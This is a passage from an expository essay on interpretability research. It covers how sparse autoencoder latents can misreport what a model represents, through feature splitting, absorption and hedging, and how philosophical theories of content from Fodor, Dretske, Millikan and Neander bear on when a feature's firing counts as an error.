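|---|---|---|
| Model does not represent a horse | No error | Mismeasurement |
| Model represents a horse | Misrepresentation, hidden by mismeasurement | Misrepresentation, correctly measured |

If the latent fires on the cow, the case falls in the right-hand column, but the firing alone cannot show which row applies. For someone who monitors a model with the latent, the most worrying case is the lower left cell, where the model is mistaken and the latent does not fire. Silence on a real horse is just as ambiguous as firing on a cow, because the model may not have recognised the horse, or it may have recognised it and the latent missed it.

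The table is based on the assumption that the model either represents a horse or does not, regardless of what an SAE shows. Most of what researchers know about mismeasurement comes from artificial data and from tasks simple enough that they can tell from the model's answers what it has computed.

### Feature splitting

The number of latents a researcher gives an SAE affects which concepts the latents seem to stand for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. A small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents divided up the same text, with one firing on letters, one on digits, and one on stretches that encode plain text. When a larger SAE has several narrower latents in place of one, this is called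 feature splitting.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had split the letter L between two latents, one firing on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Either latent alone looks like a poor detector of the letter. To find such splits, the researchers train a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They then compare the probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 for L, while no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01 for N, which had not split.

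Splitting mainly causes missed firings, and only if someone expects one narrow latent to cover everything the old label covered. The researchers do not consider it a serious problem, because the pieces are easy to identify.

### A latent that is silent on "short"

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on some of its instances. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent for female words no longer fired on them.

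The model may still treat "Lily" as a female name even though the latent did not fire on it. Chanin and colleagues tested a similar case. They gave Gemma 2 2B a list of words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. One SAE had a latent that fired on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read the S from the same activation. Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead.

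The researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. For the word "short", the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Its decoder direction overlapped with the probe's S direction about a fifth as much as the main S latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. After the researchers removed the S component from its decoder direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had represented the first letter, but the SAE had merged it with everything else about the word "short".

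The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ its direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. Most words that start with S produce the activation $\mathbf{f}_1$, but "short" always produces $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, in which case both fire on "short". Now let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 stand for the degree of absorption. The S latent reads the direction $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$, and the "short" latent writes $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$. On "short", the S latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the "short" latent has the value 1, so the rebuilt activation is

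$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The average total activity, which the penalty multiplies by $\lambda$, is

$$p_{\text{other}} + p_{\text{short}}\,(2 - \delta)$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is how often "short" occurs and $p_{\text{other}}$ is how often other S words do. This falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption, at which the S latent is completely silent on "short". In one of the researchers' simulations, the general concept was present in 25 per cent of activations and the specific one in 5 per cent. Absorption then lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25. If the decoder columns have to have length one, the "short" latent needs a value of about 1.41 instead of 1, but the total is still only 0.27.

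Absorption can occur even when the specific concept does not always imply the general one. In another simulation, the specific concept sometimes occurred without the general one, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. A weak firing may therefore be a strong one reduced by partial absorption. Top-k SAEs have no penalty on activity, but absorption occurs in them too, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

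### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues ran a version of the "short" test for every letter:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter, and find the latent or group of split latents that best detects it.
2. Collect the words on which the probe is right but all of these latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of setting each latent to zero.
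4. Count the word as a case of absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps at least slightly with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and their own for small Qwen and Llama models. Larger SAEs and those with fewer active latents had more absorption.

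The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several latents together replace the general one or the general one still fires weakly. It also covers only one kind of concept, in roughly the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B. After those layers, changing the original token has little effect because the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer.

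The choice of SAE also affects misfires. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents, and the opposite in SAEs with many. Two researchers studying the same model with different SAEs could therefore find different errors, one seeing mostly misfires and the other mostly missed firings.

### Mixing when the dictionary is too small

Absorption explains why a latent fails to fire, but not why a horse latent would fire on something that isn't a horse. One possible reason is hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. When an SAE has too few latents to give every concept its own, it tends to mix correlated concepts in one latent.

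Suppose 30 per cent of pictures show a horse without a saddle, 10 per cent show a horse with one, and the rest show neither. The SAE has a single latent, which reads and writes along one direction. If this is the model's horse direction, the SAE rebuilds the unsaddled horses perfectly but loses the saddle from the others, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the direction tilts about 17 degrees towards the saddle direction, the error on unsaddled horses rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on saddled ones falls from 1 to 0.45. The average is now 0.07, so training tilts the latent. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same training pictures as the untilted one.

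Someone runs the model on a picture of a saddle in a shop window. The model represents a saddle and no horse, but the horse latent has a value of 0.29. This misfire comes entirely from the SAE. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other instead, which can keep it from firing when both are present.

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' decoder directions shifted along the new ones. They subtracted the shift that random directions would produce. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose direction shifted most along the new one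 fired on "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links.

Making the SAE larger reduces hedging but increases absorption. An SAE large enough for every concept would avoid hedging altogether, but the researchers think real SAEs are almost certainly too small, since even very large ones seem to miss concepts.

### Too few or too many active latents

Hedging also occurs when an SAE has enough latents but too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and built an SAE whose latents matched the concepts exactly. When limited to an average of 5 active latents, this SAE had a reconstruction error of 4.88. An SAE trained under the same limit had a lower error, 2.73, even though its latents mixed correlated concepts.

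Researchers commonly compare SAEs by how well they rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. In this test, that comparison would favour the wrong SAE. Allowing 18 active latents also led to mixing, although many latents were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best average number of active latents per token is around 200 for the layers they studied in Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model. Latents were also most useful for classifying text at about that number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. There may be no single best number, since at 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

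In a Top-k SAE, only the *k* latents with the highest scores are active, so a latent can turn off because another latent's score rises. Suppose *k* is 3 and the horse latent is in third place with a score of 0.50, just ahead of another latent at 0.49. If a slight rewording of the text raises the other latent's score to 0.52, the horse latent turns off even though its own score has not changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this effect with paraphrases. They took latents that were active on a text and checked whether they were still active on a rewording of it. For rare latents in GPT-2 SAEs, meaning those active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations, the share that stayed active depended strongly on *k*:

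| Active latents (*k*) | Rare latents still active after rewording |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5 per cent |
| 64 | 59.1 per cent |
| 128 | 49.7 per cent |

Changing the size of the dictionary made a difference of only about 2 percentage points. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the largest *k*, which was the least reliable setting. With a larger *k*, the scores near the cut-off are closer together. One latent ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cut-off, and fell to 155th when the sentence was reworded without changing its content. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for those furthest above it.

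Some of these failures to activate may be correct, because a latent can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase changed. The percentages may also be different in ordinary use, because the researchers measured activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, while SAEs normally process one token at a time. They propose an additional training term that favours a text's active latents over competing latents on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the share of rare GPT-2 latents that stayed active from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, it made no real difference.

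### Different descriptions of one activation

Even a perfect reconstruction may not settle which concepts are present. Suppose the model's horse direction is (1, 0), its saddle direction is (0, 1), and a picture of a saddled horse produces the activation (1, 1). One SAE has a latent for each direction. Another has the same horse latent and a second latent that writes (−0.6, 0.8), which someone has labelled "saddle without a horse" after looking at pictures of saddles in shops. Both can rebuild the activation exactly:

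$$(1, 1) = 1\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1)$$

$$(1, 1) = 1.75\,(1, 0) + 1.25\,(-0.6, 0.8)$$

Each description uses two latents and has no error, but in the second SAE, "saddle without a horse" fires on a picture of a saddled horse. A penalty on total activity would favour the first description, whose total is 2 rather than 3. A Top-k SAE limits only the number of active latents, so it favours neither.

The sparsity penalty sometimes favours latents for combinations of features over latents for the individual features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and two would fire on a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and only one would fire. The penalty therefore favours the nine, even though the model represents "blue" and "square" separately.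 Someone who labels the blue-square latent "blue" will find that it doesn't fire on blue circles.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues address absorption by training several SAEs inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is

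$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the S latent were silent on "short", the smallest reconstruction would have no S in it, and the loss would rise. General concepts therefore tend to settle in the early latents and keep their full coverage.

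The researchers compared this design with an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B, both averaging 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate for first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and on average each letter needed one latent instead of three. The reconstruction accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 72 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

The Matryoshka design has another drawback. Its innermost group is in effect a small SAE, so it mixes correlated concepts, which is called hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues note that hedging adds some of the specific concept to what the general latent responds to, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner groups less weight in the loss to make the two effects partly cancel. In a simulation with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave almost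 perfect latents. For Gemma 2 2B, setting each group's weight to about three-quarters of the next larger group's did better on several benchmarks than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. However, one set of weights cannot balance the two effects for every latent.

A Matryoshka SAE may also leave out fine detail. In a simplified setting, *HiPACE* (2026) argues that once the general latent is in place, a specific latent fires only if

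$$\lambda < \alpha^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one more active latent and $\alpha$ is the strength of what the specific concept adds. With a high penalty, weak additions disappear. The argument depends on an extra assumption, that the smallest group does learn the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design does not guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

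### Checking whether the SAE is at fault

No SAE design avoids all these distortions, so a researcher has to check a strange firing against something else. For the horse latent, she could train a probe on the model's activations, with cows and other near-misses among the negative examples. If the latent does not fire on a horse but the probe does, the information is in the activation, so the model did pick it up. If the latent fires on the cow at night and the probe does not, the latent has probably mixed in another concept. If both fire, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of the SAE alone. However, the model may not use what the probe detects, and the probe may have learned the same misleading correlation as the latent.

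She could also look for the same latent in other SAEs, including ones of different sizes or trained from different random starting points. Leask and colleagues match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They treat GPT-2 latents as counterparts if this similarity is above 0.7. If the matching latents in the other SAEs don't misfire, the misfire probably comes from the original SAE.

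A misfire that appears in every SAE is not an accident of one training run, but it can still be a measurement error, because the SAEs may share a bias. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design can find only concepts that are arranged in the way it assumes. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else. Top-k SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. Some concepts fit neither assumption well, so the comparison should include different designs. Even then, a latent that appears in only one SAE may be wrongly dismissed as an error, since it may respond to something that the other designs cannot detect.

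The most direct check leaves the SAE out. She takes a horse direction of length one, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, from the probe or from the latent's decoder column, and removes it from the model's own activation:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

If the model was going to call the cow a horse and now does not, the direction contributed to the answer, and she can rule out that the firing exists only in the SAE. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the direction, or it may have a second copy of the information or have already moved it elsewhere, as with first letters in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B.

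A researcher who changes a latent instead of the raw activation should add back the SAE's reconstruction error, as Chanin and colleagues did in their absorption tests. Otherwise that error will also affect the output.

A firing that passes all these checks may still not be a mistake. The direction might stand for large animals, and then the model was right about the cow. To decide whether the model made a mistake, we need a theory of what the direction means.

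### Is there one correct set of features?

In the simulations, a latent is wrong if it matches none of the concepts that the researchers put into the data. Real models come with no list of concepts to check against, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of units that cannot be divided further. They argue that SAEs do not find such a set.

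To test whether an SAE with 768 latents for GPT-2 was complete, researchers added latents to it one at a time from an SAE with 1,536. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the small SAE already covered the same information. Others improved it, so they must have contained something that the small SAE lacked. One of these fired on "make sure". It was among 657 latents in the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the small one.

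To test whether latents can be divided, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a large one. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

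The first test is convincing evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, but it cannot show that a large enough one would be. The second is weaker evidence about the model itself. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and since it is also an SAE, its parts may be as artificial as the latents they replace. A model could treat Einstein as a single unit even if his direction is close to a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

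Other researchers write as if true features existed and only had to be found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that SAEs learn "correct features" only with the right number of active latents, but their clearest evidence comes from simulations in which correct features exist by design. Bussmann and colleagues claim more modestly that the problems with larger SAEs come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits. The large drop in absorption supports this claim, but a better method of finding general concepts does not show that only one set of concepts is right.

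Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true description, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A network might likewise have several good descriptions, and researchers should judge them by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this pluralist view, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes that just one description can be true.

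The disagreement matters most for split latents. If there is one correct set of features, the model has either a single feature for the letter L or separate ones for "l" and "L", and at least one of the two SAEs is wrong. A pluralist can accept both SAEs, using the single latent to study spelling and the pair to study capital letters.

The two views are closer on absorption. Anyone who expects true features will call the S latent defective because the model's S feature is active on "short" but the latent doesn't fire. A pluralist could accept "starts with S, except for 'short'" as an accurate description of when the latent fires, but still call the latent defective for a particular purpose, such as stopping the model from using the letter S. If she switches the latent off, the model will still get the S in "short" from the other latent. When Chanin and colleagues changed letter latents to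 make the model name a different first letter, some words changed completely and others not at all, and absorption is one possible reason.

Pluralists can therefore still judge some SAEs better than others. Whether removing the S component from the "short" latent changes the model's answer does not depend on which dictionary a researcher prefers. We can use such effects to define mismeasurement without assuming a unique set of features. A latent mismeasures the model if its label leads to false predictions about what happens when someone adds or removes its direction. The horse latent that fires at 0.29 on a saddle in a shop is then defective both for pluralists and for people who believe in true features, provided the model does nothing horse-related with the picture. If the model treats a cow as it treats horses, the two views may differ again. Someone who believes in true features will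 expect the model to contain either a horse feature or a feature for large animals, while a pluralist may think that both descriptions are acceptable and that the firing is an error under only one of them.

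## What would make a firing wrong and not part of the feature's meaning?

Suppose a horse feature fires on a cow at night, and a researcher has ruled out the sparse autoencoder as the cause. The horse direction is present in the model's own activation, and the model then processes the cow as it would a horse. A colleague can still object that the feature stands for "horse, or cow at night", so the firing was correct. Answering this objection requires a theory of content, which explains what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Philosophers have worked on such theories for decades, mostly for brains and simple animals, and several of their answers also apply to networks.

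### The disjunction problem

A red light on a dashboard means "low oil" because engineers decided it would. Nobody decided what a brain state means, so philosophers looked for a physical relation that could give it a meaning. Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, compares two candidates, resemblance and causation. He rejects resemblance partly because a tiger resembles every other tiger, but a thought about one tiger is not about the others. Causation picks out the right tiger, but it makes error hard to explain. A horse can cause a firing only if there is a horse, so if a feature represents whatever caused it to fire, what it represents is always there.

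It seems better to say that a feature stands for its usual causes and that unusual causes produce errors. But the same difficulty returns:

1. The feature fires on horses and also on cows at night.
2. By the theory, it stands for whatever reliably makes it fire.
3. Cows at night do this reliably too, at the right distance and in poor enough light.
4. "Horse, or cow at night" therefore covers the feature's causes better than "horse" does.
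5. So the feature stands for "horse, or cow at night", and its firing on the cow was correct.

Anyone can repeat these steps for every other misfire. Robert Cummins, in a chapter called *Covariance II*, observes that whatever leads a causal theorist to suspect an error is, for that theorist, a better reason to think he has misdescribed the content. In terms of probability, if $F$ is a firing and $H$ and $C$ are two concepts that never apply together, then

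$$P(H \text{ or } C \mid F) = P(H \mid F) + P(C \mid F)$$

which is never smaller than $P(H \mid F)$. The widest label of all, "whatever makes this feature fire", has a precision of 100 per cent by definition.

Fodor briefly favoured the view that a state stands for whatever would cause it under ideal conditions. On this view, a horse feature that fires at a cow at night is in error, because the cow would not set it off in good light. But which conditions are ideal depends on what the feature stands for. Good light is suitable for detecting horses but not for detecting dusk or silhouettes. We would therefore need to know the feature's meaning before we could choose the conditions that are supposed to determine it.

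### Other kinds of correlation

Some philosophers think correlational theories were abandoned too early. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that a positive correlation need not be perfect. If a state stands for what it is positively correlated with, it can still occur when that thing is absent.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober add that Fodor's argument treats correlation as a high conditional probability, which is not what statisticians mean by the word. In their example, a state raises the probability of X from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowers the probability of "X or Y" from 0.82 to 0.61. If a theory assigns content by increases in probability, the state means X rather than "X or Y", so it is wrong whenever Y causes it.

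The example works because Y makes the state less likely. The state occurs in about 45 per cent of all cases but in only 15 per cent of Y cases. Cows at night are different. In the earlier test on 10,000 pictures, the horse feature fired on 0.8 per cent of all pictures, on 60 of the 100 horses, and on 15 of the 20 cows at night. Four ways of measuring the connection give these results:

| Measure | Horse | Cow at night | Either |
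|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the concept, given a firing | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Rise in that probability due to the firing | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Probability of a firing, given the concept | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

None of the four measures ranks "horse" first. Three put the wider meaning, "horse or cow at night", first, and the last puts "cow at night" first. On the second measure, the rise for the wider meaning is the sum of the rises for "horse" and "cow at night". The wider meaning therefore ranks above "horse" whenever cows at night make a firing more likely than usual, as they must if the misfire is systematic.

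Correlational theories also face the distality problem. A horse reflects light into a camera, the light produces a pattern of pixels, early layers of the network detect edges in the pattern, and then the feature fires. Each of these steps is correlated with the firing, and the later ones usually more strongly. If the feature stands for whatever correlates most strongly with its firing, it is likely to stand for a pattern of pixels. The cow at night produces much the same pattern, so firing at the cow would again not count as an error. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both. An oddly constructed measure did solve both, but it failed once they required that X and Y each make the state more likely.

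In another paper, Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, ask what would be evidence for one content over another, and leave aside what makes it the content. They score each hypothesis by how well it should predict new data:

$$\text{AIC} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{fitted model}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data. Each extra quantity worsens a model's score, so a model that fits perfectly can score worse than one that allows for error. "Horse" and "horse, or cow at night" require the same number of quantities, so the one that fits better scores better. On the horse feature's firings, the logarithm is about −211 for "horse" and −122 for the wider concept, so the wider concept scores better. With the other figures unchanged, "horse" would score better only if the feature fired on at most 2 of the 20 cows at night.

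Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe someone who puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, then reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry exactly as much information about the object as before, so no measure of correlation can detect the mistake. The mistake appears only in what she does with the information, which suggests that an account of error must also consider how information is used.

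### Dretske's indicators

In his 1981 book, Fred Dretske began with a strict version of the correlational theory, in which a state carries the information that there is a horse only if, given the state, the probability of a horse is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske used learning to explain how errors arise. While someone is learning a concept, a teacher makes sure the examples are clear. Once the learner has a state that responds to those examples, poorer signals can also set it off when no horse is there, and then its content is false.

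This account seems to suit neural networks, which have a separate training period, but it makes error depend on which pictures the training set happens to contain. Suppose the training pictures show horses only in daylight and no cows at night. The feature learns to fire on horses, and on this account, firing on a cow at night after training is an error. But the training set may lack cows at night only by accident, and the feature would have fired on one if it had been included. So the feature already indicated "horse, or something that looks like this" during training, and the missing pictures only kept anyone from noticing. Training sets also contain mislabelled and ambiguous pictures, so even during training, the probability that a horse is present when the feature fires is never really 1.

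Dretske later appealed to functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. On his account, an internal state that indicates something acquires the function of indicating it when the system puts the state in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. In a network, training might strengthen the path from a feature to the answer "horse" because the feature indicates horses and the answer is therefore usually right. The feature then has the function of indicating horses, and it performs that function badly when it fires on a cow.

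A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a feature can likewise have a function that it fails to perform. This is the great advantage of basing a feature's meaning on its function rather than on its correlations. But the function is hard to identify, because throughout training the feature indicated several things, including horses, horse-shaped outlines and certain patterns of edges, and all of them can help explain why training strengthened the path.

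### Fodor's mice and shrews

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, doesn't rely on functions. Shrews look like mice, so someone who sees a shrew sometimes thinks "mouse". Fodor argues that the connection between shrews and this thought depends on the connection between mice and the thought, but not the other way round. If mice didn't make her think "mouse", shrews wouldn't either. But if she learned to tell the animals apart, only mice would cause the thought. On this account, a state stands for the cause that its other causes depend on. If neither connection depended on the other, the state would mean "mouse or shrew".

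The theory gives a reason for calling the response to the shrew an error without relying on how often shrews appear or on any history. For the horse feature, the test would be whether the response to cows at night could disappear while the response to horses remained.

Cummins objects that the answer depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. Mice cause the thought "mouse" by looking mousy, and shrews look mousy too. If the look stopped causing the thought, neither animal would cause it. But if mice lost the look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, shrews would still cause the thought, and if shrews lost it, mice still would. Fodor gets his asymmetry by breaking the link between look and thought for mice, but the link between animal and look for shrews. Cummins admits that a defender could add rules about which link to break, but he doubts that the theory would then explain why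 the thought is about mice.

He also describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her internal state would not exist if the tribe had no interest in mice, and it would not be connected with mice if she had not practised on shrews. Neither its connection with mice nor its connection with shrews is more basic, yet the state seems to be about mice.

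Retraining a network gives a concrete example of the objection. If researchers add training examples of cows at night, labeled "cow", the feature may stop firing on cows and keep firing on horses. If they instead relabel the horses and reward the network for picking out cows at night, the feature may end up firing only on cows. So the feature's connection to horses can survive without its connection to cows, and vice versa. Fodor needs a reason to count only the first kind of retraining, and he can't say that the feature means "horse", because that is what his theory is supposed to explain.

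### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan also uses functions, but she looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) explains the theory with Millikan's example of beavers. A beaver that notices danger splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so the splash means "danger here, now" and is false when there is no danger, however often that happens.

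A horse feature's consumers are the later layers that use its activation. In a classifier, these layers helped lower the loss during training by producing the answer "horse" when the picture showed a horse. If the feature fires on a cow, they still produce "horse", which is wrong. The theory also has a reply to the distality problem, because a pattern of pixels was useful to the classifier only when it came from a horse.

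Mendelovici argues that Millikan's theory cannot consistently allow for states that are wrong every time but still useful, because on that theory whatever made a state useful becomes its content. Suppose that nothing in the world really has a colour. Seeing tomatoes as red would then always be an error, although it would still help people find ripe ones.

Language models may provide cases of this kind. Suppose a model trained on horoscopes has a feature that fires on passages about the influence of Saturn. If the feature represents Saturn's influence on people's lives, it is always wrong, because there is no such influence. But during training the feature helped predict what astrologers write, so on Millikan's account it more plausibly represents something about the text, and it is usually right. That may be the better description, but it shows that, under this theory, what looked like a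 useful false representation counts as a true one about something else.

### The frog

Functions may not settle the content even in a very simple animal. A frog snaps at flies. It also snaps at other small, dark, moving things, including the metal pellets that experimenters throw past it. A state in its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers have proposed several contents for it:

| Content | Fly | Edible moth | Metal pellet |
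|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Frog food | correct | correct | wrong |
| Small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

The frog behaves the same way whichever row is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly food, so frogs that snapped at them generally got fed. Fodor concluded that appealing to natural selection does not settle which row is right. *Darwin and Disjunction* (Shapiro, 1992) quotes him as saying that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help", where teleology means explanation by purpose.

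A follower of Millikan can answer that snapping kept the frogs alive because it got them food, not because its targets were dark. On this view, the content is "food", and firing at a pellet is an error.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to size, contrast and movement, and it evolved to do so because things that looked and moved that way were usually food. It cannot respond to nutritiousness, because no light carries that information to the frog's eyes. On her view, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Her main support is that neuroscientists explain toad and frog vision by the visible properties that the animals' cells respond to.

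On her account, the frog saw correctly that something small and dark was moving and then swallowed a useless pellet, so this is not an error of vision. Vision can still go wrong, for example when brain damage makes a toad snap at objects that are far too large. Critics object that this account leaves too little room for error, because it counts the most familiar example of a mistaken frog as correct.

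On Millikan's theory, the firing for the cow at night is an error, because the later layers needed a horse to be present for their answer to be right. If training shaped the feature to respond to a certain outline, Neander's approach suggests that the feature represents that outline, and the firing was correct because the cow had it. The network's final answer, "horse", is wrong on both theories, but Millikan's places the mistake in the feature, while Neander's places it in the step from the outline to the answer. The guitar that produced a horse reading through overlapping directions had no horse-like outline, so that firing would be an error on either theory if it was strong enough to affect later layers.

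### Swampman, and functions that come from learning

If content depends on history, an exact copy without the history has no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a perfect duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" walks and talks like anyone else. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on theories like Millikan's, its internal states are not about anything and cannot be wrong.

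The same story works for networks. Suppose someone fills a network with random weights and, by chance, gets the exact weights of a trained horse classifier. Both networks call the same cow a horse, but according to a historical theory only the trained one has made a mistake. Some people think this refutes the theory, while others accept it, as they might accept that a corkscrew-shaped rock that can't open a bottle isn't a broken corkscrew. If the theory is right, an interpretability researcher can't tell what a network's features mean from the weights alone, and also has to know something about the training.

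If networks have functions, evolution can't be the only source of functions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend Nicholas Shea's theory, which allows functions to come from learning and design as well. In his account, a system's internal states get their content from their role in producing successful behaviour, provided that some process such as learning from feedback has made that behaviour stable. Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they acquire it as Swampman learns from its surroundings.

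This theory fits neural networks better than any purely evolutionary one, because training is a feedback process that stabilises successful behaviour. It also implies that researchers should study the task on which training rewarded the model and how the feature contributes to success at it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's tests for representations in language models likewise check whether a model uses the information in a state.

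It is hard to say what counted as success in training. The classifier was rewarded for matching the labels in the training set, not for recognising horses as such. If the labellers had mistaken several cows at night for horses, the network succeeded by agreeing with them. We could say that the feature's function is to detect horses and that some of the feedback was faulty, or that its function is to detect what these people would call a horse. In the second case, the firing on the cow may be correct.

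### The problem comes to interpretability

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought these arguments to interpretability researchers in April 2025, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They point out that researchers who look for activations that correlate with horses are taking the same approach as the early causal theorists, and will run into the same problem.

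In Wentworth's version of the cow at night, an image generator that removes noise from pictures cleans up the cow as though it were a horse. A researcher looking for a direction that is active if and only if there is a horse will reject the true horse direction. If she studies it anyway, she may mistake the generator's errors for extra meanings and call the direction polysemantic. Better data would not help her, since the direction really does respond to cows at night.

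The two describe theories like Millikan's as one way out. The heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, an activation might stand for horses because training optimised it to occur when horses are present, even if the optimisation was imperfect. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for as well as what the trained network does. Wentworth presents this theory as proof that the problem can be tackled, without insisting that the theory is right. Methods based on correlation alone do not address the problem.

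### Replies from readers

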